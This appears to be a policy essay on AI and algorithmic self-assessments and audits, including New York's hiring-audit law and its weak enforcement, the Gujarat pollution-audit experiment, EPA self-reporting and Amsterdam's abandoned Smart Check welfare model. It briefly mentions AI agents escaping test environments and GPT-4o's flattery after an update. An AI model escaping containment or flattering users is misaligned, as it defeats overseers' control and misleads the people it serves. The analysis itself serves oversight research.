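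Some employers appear to hide audits they should publish. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

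Employers have a financial reason not to publish a low ratio. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A published low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits because one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Eleven auditors conducted the audits, led by Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group with 20% of the reports each and BABL AI with 16%.

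| What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Source of the data | Real use of the tool in 75% of reports, test data in 16%, unclear in 9% |
| Date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires | Not identifiable in 86% of audits |
| Job for which the employer used the tool | Not identifiable in 62% of audits |
| Applicants whose race or sex was unknown | Reported in 83% of audits |
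| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |

The last row shows that auditors apply even a simple formula inconsistently. The law compares each group with the most-selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. Auditors disagreed about which groups to include when identifying the most-selected one.

The 53% figure is the share of audits with at least one ratio below 0.8, while Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found only nine of 386, or about 2%, below that level. This explains much of the difference. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all their combinations can report 23 ratios. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about four in ten audits would contain at least one low ratio. The later study also covers more audits and another year. Its result weakens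 the suspicion that employers publish only flattering audits, because more than half of the published ones contain a ratio low enough to draw the attention of a plaintiff's lawyer. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

A good ratio may reveal little about the employer that posts it, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and one employer contributed 50 of each. At that employer, the tool advances 40% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.5. At the other employers, it advances 40% of both. The ratio for the whole pool is about 0.98, and the first employer can post it. Readers often cannot tell how much of the data in a pooled audit came from the employer that posted it.

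Gerchick and colleagues found signs of pooling or shared analyses in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue. Many of the results were identical, and all of the duplicates they found were in audits by DCI Consulting Group. The researchers don't allege a violation, because the law may allow such overlap. But the reports did not explain it, so a reader cannot tell whom the figures describe.

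Test data can be worse. The law permits it when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's race or sex, so the ratios between groups will usually be close to 1 in a large sample, even if the tool's scores for real applicants differ by race or sex.

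### Missing applicants can reverse a result

Auditors leave applicants of unknown race or sex out of the ratios, and several audits left out far more applicants than they included. To measure the possible effect, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest ratios each group could have if all the missing applicants belonged to it.

When some applicants do not state their race, a published ratio can be consistent with either serious discrimination against Black applicants or none. Suppose a tool advanced 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of applicants from the group with the highest selection rate. The reported ratio of the two rates would be 0.8. Now suppose another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the rate for Black applicants would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it advanced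 all 50 instead, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2.

By this method, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the reported ratios. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do.

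Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the filings almost never include ratios for the smallest groups. The omitted groups are mostly Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The omission is statistically sound, because a ratio based on six people means little. Pooling data across employers could help by producing larger samples of these groups, but it would hide what each employer does.

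### How auditors describe the work

Auditors can struggle to get the data they need before they calculate anything. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. The law puts its duties on employers, but vendors usually hold the data and are reluctant to release it. One auditor described being aggressive with a vendor to get the data needed for a proper audit. Others encountered non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers.

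The city gave little guidance on which data to choose. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees denied doing this themselves. However, the researchers sent 42 invitations, and those who agreed to discuss their methods may be more careful than those who refused.

The rules forbid auditors from inferring race or sex from other information, but interviewees said the practice continues, often through guesses based on names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. If an auditor assigned applicants to the two groups at random, the groups would have nearly the same selection rate even if the tool rejected every woman.

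The auditors also disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. The law bars a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but many of the interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some also sold advice on how to improve the results. Others thought an auditor should only give a grade, and pointed out that US law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. There is some case for giving advice, though, because one auditor needed clients to improve their record-keeping before a decent audit was possible. According to the interviews, some early audits were done by another department of the employer, which is hard to defend as independent under any definition.

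One auditor in the sample of 116 gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even where data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm failed a tool. The firm may be lenient, or its clients may not publish failed audits.

### One problem or seventeen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and is supposed to check the auditors' work. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published Audit Report 2024-N-6 on DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

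Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller called the violations potential because nobody had investigated them fully, and one company may account for several, so the figures do not show that half of the companies broke the law. They do show that two public bodies reached very different results from the same documents. DCWP had the weaker procedure. DLA Piper reports that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

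DCWP's review also could not detect the most basic violation, which is never commissioning an audit. DCWP took its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it could only find flaws in existing audits.

For those employers, the city relied on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools. The helpline failed to route 75% of the calls to DCWP, and it told one caller to complain to the employer. Even if 311 routed every call correctly, complaints would reveal few violations, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the recruiter gave to the score.

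DCWP replied that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints, which is fair for an agency with many other laws to enforce. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but that claim is weak because its main source of evidence was a complaint line that did not work. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint tracking and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to take the steps most likely to reveal employers that had skipped the audit: studying why there were so few complaints, creating a process for finding violations without complaints, and fully investigating the violations the Comptroller had identified.

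### Tougher enforcement, but of other laws

DCWP changed sharply in January 2026, when a new mayor took office and Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took charge of the agency. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists the cases from the first months, including a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment against an employment agency with more than $2.2 million in penalties. None of the listed cases concerns hiring software.

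By August the hiring law had produced little visible activity. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. Their law firm advises employers, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger, but later developments support their warning. In an autumn speech, Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. DCWP has also gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's November client note, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), includes automated hiring tools among the systems that companies should inventory before the agency contacts them.

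Unlike outside researchers, an agency with analysts could ask 100 large employers how their recruiters use scores, require evidence for the answers, and publish the share that needed an audit but didn't have one. Wright and colleagues thought the law didn't let the city start such inquiries on its own, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could enforce the law proactively and had rarely done so.

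Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's Local Law 144 but requires only notices, not audits. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers will have a reason to test their tools. But they won't have to publish the results, and they can keep an unfavourable test private unless a court orders them to produce it.

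### Europe audits the procedure

A New York auditor calculates the result, whereas under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform writes its own assessment of systemic risks and an auditor examines whether the platform met its duties. The DSA Observatory found that auditors mostly checked procedure in the first audits under the Act.

New York requires a measurement but imposes no consequence for a bad result. The EU requires platforms to respond to an unfavourable audit opinion, but that opinion may be based on paperwork rather than a measurement.

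The European Commission's decisions can serve as a later check on both a platform's risk assessment and its audit. In its December 2025 decision against the social network X, the Commission objected to X's paid blue checkmarks, which could mislead users about who had been verified, to flaws in its public advertisement archive, and to obstacles for researchers seeking public data. An auditor can check these specific duties by using the product, searching the archive or applying for the data, so the decision is a fair standard for judging how thorough X's auditors were on those three points. It is a poor test of the risk assessment because it did not settle whether X had rated its systemic risks accurately, so it can't show whether an auditor should have challenged those ratings.

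### What a hired auditor can and cannot fix

An auditor chosen and paid by the filer can still report unwelcome facts. More than half of the New York audits contain a ratio below 0.8, a figure that few employers would probably volunteer in a self-assessment questionnaire. By comparison, the Canadian department that answered "little to no impact" for its employment insurance model gave readers no measurement they could use to dispute that answer.

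Some of the benefit never becomes public, because a company that fixes a tool after a private warning helps its applicants even if it publishes nothing. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients who had been "frugal" with their data gave full access once early results suggested a problem. Another compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data and ending in acceptance. Audits also gave staff a single document about a system and a reason to discuss it. The auditors were describing the value of their own services, but they reported specific changes in behaviour.

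The New York evidence also helps distinguish problems caused by who pays the auditor from problems that would remain if the city paid.

| Weakness | Would it remain if the city chose and paid the auditor? |
|---|---|
| Favourable selection of data | Less likely, though the vendor would still control access |
| Auditors who sell advice to the companies they audit | Mostly avoidable |
| Employers that keep bad results private | No, if the auditor sent every report to the city |
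| Applicants of unknown race or sex | Yes |
| Pooled data and scores compared only with the median | Yes, because the rules allow both |
| Employers that decide the law does not cover them | Yes |

The last row probably accounts for more of the missing information than all the others. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them, so no auditor would have examined their tools. To check those answers, the city would need each employer to file a short statement of which hiring software it uses, how recruiters use the scores and why it believes no audit is required. Payment is also a concern, and the next section covers experiments on how auditors behave when someone other than the client chooses and pays them.

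## What would make self-assessment informative?

A self-assessment is unlikely to be informative unless the filer has a reason to examine its own system closely and report what it finds. Economists have studied two such reasons. Customers may assume the worst about a company that discloses nothing, and a regulator may punish a hidden problem more heavily than one the company reports. Much of the evidence on how filers and auditors respond to incentives comes from pollution control, where regulators also rely on companies' own reports and on auditors the companies pay.

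### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, explained why companies might disclose the quality of their products even if no law made them. Suppose five companies sell hiring software. If buyers knew how well each product worked, they would pay $100 a month for the best and $80, $60, $40 and $20 for the others. But buyers can't tell the products apart, so they offer the average, $60, to every company that hasn't proved its quality. The two best companies can earn more by publishing proof. Once they do, the average among the other three falls to $40, so the $60 company publishes too. The last two products are worth $30 on average, so the $40 company also has a reason to publish. Buyers can then conclude that the one company that hasn't published has the worst product.

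This works only if buyers can verify the claims. Otherwise all five companies would claim to be worth $100. Disclosure also has to be cheap. If it costs $15 a month, the $40 company would keep only $25 after publishing, so it would stay silent and collect $30. Buyers also have to notice silence and know what it means. A New York job seeker who finds no hiring audit can't tell what its absence means.

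Government filings fit the theory worst, because visa applicants can't choose a different immigration department. Model cards fit it better, because business customers can choose between AI developers. In Stanford's transparency index, the companies that sell mainly to businesses were the most open.

### The price of a confession

Where customers can't put pressure on a filer, penalties might. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled a regulator that inspects people at random but lets violators confess first. A violator confesses if:

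cost of confessing ≤ chance of detection × cost of getting caught

Suppose a company is hiding a violation that would cost it $1 million if the regulator found it, and the regulator finds 5% of such violations. Staying silent costs the company $50,000 on average, so confessing saves money only if it costs less than that. If the company expects a confession to bring a $20,000 fine and $100,000 in lawsuits and lost business, it will stay silent. To change that decision without making confession cheaper, the regulator would have to find at least 12% of violations or raise the cost of getting caught to $2.4 million. New York employers with a low impact ratio face a similar choice.

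Making confession almost free would also encourage violations. Suppose a company can save $30,000 by skipping a required test. It will run the test if it expects skipping it to cost $50,000 in penalties. But if the regulator charges only $10,000 for a confession, the company can skip the test, confess and still be $20,000 better off. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to set the penalty for confessing equal to the penalty a silent violator can expect on average, or slightly lower. Violators then confess, but breaking the rule is no more attractive than before. The regulator also saves money because it doesn't have to inspect companies that have confessed. If 200 of 1,000 companies are in violation and the regulator inspects 5% of those that haven't confessed, it makes 50 inspections when none confess and 40 when all 200 violators do.

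The model assumes that violators know what they have done, but organisations that use AI often don't. An organisation that has never tested its system for bias has no results to disclose. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives two examples. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. A penalty for hiding bad results would give such organisations another reason not to test. The law would therefore have to require testing as well as honest reporting of the results.

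### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of its most polluting factories since 1996. As in New York, the companies choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left about half of the plants in the existing system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated a random 20% of these auditors' visits without warning the plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid the auditors more for accuracy.

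The experiment measured honesty unusually well because the researchers also had staff repeat readings at plants in the old system. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report for its funder, includes the results for particles in smoke.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with assigned auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fee | About 24,000 rupees ($510) | 45,000 rupees ($960) in the first year |
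| Particle readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 6% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors placed nearly three-quarters of the particle readings in that band, although less than a fifth belonged there. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings. A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, much more than the average fee.

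Some firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully where they had been assigned to the plant, so the improvement didn't come simply from finding more honest auditors. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old system, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

The experiment can't show which measure mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. More scrutiny alone was not enough. In another part of the project, the regulator raised its inspections of some plants from two to four a year and cited them for more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was because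 several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

These findings apply most directly to AI filings that report a number others can measure again, such as the selection rates in a hiring audit or the share of benefit claims a model wrongly closes. A lab's judgement that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low" is harder to recheck.

### Polluters that reported themselves

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find a violation through their own checks, report it within 21 days and, in most cases, correct it within 60. Violations don't qualify if they caused serious harm or are similar to other recent violations at the same facility.

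Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. In an early version of the analysis, a working paper (Toffel and Short, 2008), they matched 688 facilities that had reported themselves with about 19,300 that had not. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Among facilities that had to report abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, from events such as tank ruptures, these releases became 20% less frequent at the self-reporters, relative to the matched facilities.

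The improvement was concentrated among facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with recent violations they fell by 7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Regulators cut inspections of self-reporters with clean records by 23% but did not detectably change their scrutiny of self-reporters with recent violations.

A self-report may therefore be a good sign from an organisation that already follows the rules, but be of little use in judging one that doesn't. Self-reporting may also not have caused the improvement, since a company that appoints a more careful manager might both report old violations and have fewer accidents. The facilities also supplied their own accident figures, so the result depends partly on their honesty. Short's later work with Toffel suggests that regulators should keep checking companies that promise to police themselves. *Virtue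 or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, summarises the finding as showing that watching companies is more effective than warning them.

### Smart Check, a model that failed its trial

Amsterdam tested its own claims about an AI system, Smart Check, on real cases, then dropped the system. Smart Check was a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. It used 15 data points on matters such as income, assets, housing and earlier benefits. An enforcement officer checked each application it flagged, a colleague carried out any investigation, and a third employee made the final decision.

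The city prepared thoroughly, and its entry in the Dutch register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists several assessments, including ones on privacy and human rights. It also makes two claims that a trial could disprove: that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, and that it treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age and nationality. The city planned to test the model on real applications in a pilot from April to July 2023, and then decide whether the new method was better for residents.

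The city had found bias in earlier tests and revised the model. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city concluded that the system was still not fair and effective, and abandoned it.

Amsterdam was also unusually open. Journalists had waited months or even years for similar records from other agencies, but Amsterdam gave them everything they requested immediately, before the pilot. Lighthouse Reports attributes this to the city's confidence that it had designed a fair system, and Grossman and Milgrom would expect an organisation with good news to behave this way. But the city also released data on how the model had scored real applicants, which helped outsiders study the failure.

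A trial on real applications stopped Smart Check after the written assessments had not, but the trial exposed applicants to a biased model for several months. The public filing was never updated to include the result. The version last changed in September 2025 still makes both claims. It marks the system as out of use, with an end date of September 2023, but gives no reason for the withdrawal. An official in another city could easily read the entry as a recommendation.

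### Let someone else decide what the rule covers

The Gujarat reforms did not solve the problem of missing filings. Between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit report in a given year, although the researchers had confirmed that all the plants were eligible. Much of this non-filing went unpunished. Plants that didn't file usually claimed that the rule didn't apply to them, much as New York employers do.

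A regulator could extend the short statement that New York would need from employers to every system that scores, ranks or makes decisions about people. An official outside the organisation would then decide which systems need a full assessment. The statements would also provide the list of covered systems that most regimes lack. The workload looks manageable for a government. If each statement took an hour to read, one official could get through all 409 systems in Canada's register in about eleven weeks. Covering every employer in a large city would take far longer, so a regulator might start with the largest employers.

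The official would still depend on the organisation's description, and a department that wants to avoid an assessment could describe a scoring tool as a filing aid. Random visits to the staff who use the tools would help. Some regulators would also need new legal powers. *The Regulatory Logic of the Self-evaluation Tool and Its Legal Adaptation* (Zhang Li, 2025), a study of Chinese administrative law, argues that an agency should need authority from a higher-level law before it can make self-assessment compulsory and judge its content, and that lower-level rules should not extend the duty to more organisations.

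### Ratings that can turn out to be wrong

A dated prediction is easier to test than a rating such as "moderate" or "little to no impact". Canada's employment department could have predicted that, in a random check of 1,000 claims its model closed in the first year, no more than 20 would deserve a higher payment. If the check found 60, the department and the public would know the assessment was wrong. The department already checks claims by hand, so the extra cost would be small.

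For less frequent events, a filer could state a probability. Forecasters often judge such estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of a serious incident is 40%. A filer that states 40% will score 0.24 on average, while one that states 5% to look safe will score 0.36. One result proves little, but a regulator with fifty results could see whether a filer habitually understates its risks.

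Some teams would struggle to make such predictions. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, studied 107 internal assessments at a large audio-streaming platform and interviewed eight of the people involved. Teams often lacked adequate measures of harm, baselines to compare them with, or thresholds for action. If the regulator demanded a number, some would guess, but a poor guess would at least reveal that the team didn't know. Filers might also choose predictions that are almost certain to come true, so the regulator should set the questions. For catastrophic risks, it could ask about near misses, such as how often AI agents will escape a test environment in the next six months.

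Someone then has to match the predictions with events. Each filing could carry an identifier that the organisation must cite in any later incident report, and auditors and courts could use it too. China's filing numbers could serve this purpose. California could keep incident reports confidential but publish each incident's identifier and severity, so that researchers could compare the severity with the earlier ratings.

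An identifier is easy to issue, but assigning an incident to one system may be difficult. In the assessments Ashar and colleagues studied, staff said they could not always anticipate harms because what users saw depended on several connected systems. ArriveCAN's wrong quarantine notices also passed through the software of two agencies. People reporting incidents should therefore be able to cite several filings. A company might also report fewer incidents if each one publicly counted against its ratings, which is a reason to combine identifiers with penalties for concealment.

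### Recheck a random sample

Random rechecks have the best evidence of any change discussed here, although the Gujarat experiment tested them only together with other changes. Auditors did not know which visits staff would repeat, so they had a reason to be careful every time.

Gujarat's 20% rate would be practical for small registers. For Canada's roughly 25 published assessments, it would mean five reviews, each taking perhaps one to three months. An organisation with five filings would have about a 67% chance of having at least one reviewed. Where there are few filers, a regulator can check them all. Zhang Li reports that since 2019, hospitals and other centres that run drug trials in China have filed a self-assessment instead of applying for a licence, and inspectors follow up within 60 working days.

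The main difficulty is that two honest reviewers may disagree about an AI system, while two people using the same pollution meter would not disagree in that way about its reading. Reviewers could begin with factual answers, such as whether the system connects to other software. For answers that require judgement, the regulator would first need to measure how often independent reviewers agree. Outsiders also need a legal right to see the evidence. METR can now examine AI labs' internal data only on terms the labs accept.

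For grave or irreversible risks, Zhang Li would go further and require filers to commission an outside body to do the assessment, while remaining responsible for the result. The Gujarat findings suggest amending this proposal, because an assessment by a body that the filer chooses and pays could become as unreliable as the old pollution audits.

### Give assessments an expiry date

An assessment covers one version of a system in one setting. GPT-4o's flattery and ArriveCAN's faulty notices both came from updates made long after the published assessments. Nobody knows how often a new assessment would catch such a failure, so the argument for requiring one relies on examples and common sense.

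A full assessment before every release would be unworkable for software that changes weekly. The platform teams that Ashar and colleagues studied had little time to wait for researchers to evaluate new methods before changing their products. A regulator could ask for a short note on each change, and a full assessment only when the change affects which people the system covers, what data it uses or what it can do without human approval. The Smart Check pilot suggests that the first use on real cases should also require a full assessment.

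Companies could avoid the rule by splitting a major update into several minor ones. An expiry date would limit this. If every assessment lapsed after a year, a company would need a new one at least once a year, whatever it called its updates.

### Punish lies and protect corrections

Kaplow and Shavell's model and the EPA's policy both support treating a concealed error more harshly than a self-reported one. A filer that discovers its rating was wrong could have 21 days to correct it without a penalty, but would face a large penalty for knowingly leaving a false rating in place. Anthropic publicly raised one of its own ratings after finding that it had overlooked a gap in its safeguards, and a regulator should want other labs to do the same.

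The EPA's experience shows how easily regulators can discourage such corrections. Some agency staff told Toffel and Short that they regarded a self-report as a warning sign that the company was hiding other problems. Zhang Li raises a related concern about China, where agencies could treat a self-assessment as a lead for a targeted inspection, which would not count towards the limit on routine inspections. A regulator could promise that a prompt correction won't by itself lead to extra inspections. Since self-reporters with poor records did not clearly improve, the promise could apply only to filers with good records.

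Penalties for false statements could also backfire by giving companies' lawyers a reason to replace specific claims with boilerplate. Regulators would need to require specific predictions before increasing the penalty for false ones.

### Would publication make filers less candid?

People may write less honestly about their system's faults if journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers will read the result. Ashar and colleagues studied only internal assessments, so they can't settle this, but they did find admissions that a company might want to keep private. Teams wrote that errors could cancel genuine users' subscriptions, and that recommending popular artists could make it harder for newer ones to earn a living. The researchers promised their interviewees anonymity and encouraged them to be honest.

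The assessments were hard to do well even though they were secret. Teams lacked time, engineers and usable data, and some had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood. Staff lost motivation when the process felt like overhead or when they couldn't see what it would change. The assessments still led to better recommendations and less unnecessary use of data. An internal process can therefore be worthwhile, but keeping every filing secret would leave most of these problems unsolved.

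Zhang Li proposes that, unless a law provides otherwise, other state bodies should not use a self-assessment as evidence for decisions against the filer. This would remove one reason to hide bad news. Extending the protection to private lawsuits would be harder to justify, since it could deprive a rejected job applicant of the best evidence of discrimination.

Trade secrets and security justify withholding particular details better than they justify withholding whole assessments. A regulator can receive the full document and publish part of it, as China's does, as long as the law specifies what the public part must contain. The Smart Check entry shows that even a fraud-detection system can have a fairly detailed public record, including the kinds of data it uses. If a company redacts an outside evaluator's report, the evaluator can say which redactions matter, as the investigators of the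 Hugging Face break-in did.

A more detailed form can also teach filers what to write. Gujarat's auditors knew what a compliant reading looked like and supplied it. The temptation depends partly on what the filing is for. Zhang Li identifies three legal forms of self-assessment, each of which gives the filer a different reason to shade its answers:

| Legal form | What the filer gains | Likely temptation |
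|---|---|---|
| A duty | No penalty for failing to file | Do the minimum |
| A condition for approval | Permission to go ahead | Give the answers that secure approval |
| A factor in supervision | Fewer or lighter inspections | Appear more careful than it is |

Zhang Li warns that regulators, too, may be tempted to use a self-assessment as an excuse to delay their own checks, and cites criticism that US aviation officials reviewed Boeing's self-certification only superficially before two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

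Better questions can make formulaic answers harder to write. One question on the streaming platform's form asked for realistic worst-case scenarios if the system made errors, which is harder to answer with stock text than a question about whether the stakes are high. Reviewers could also ask new questions in each year's random rechecks, so filers could not prepare every answer in advance. Reviewers would need to keep some questions the same to tell whether the filings were improving.
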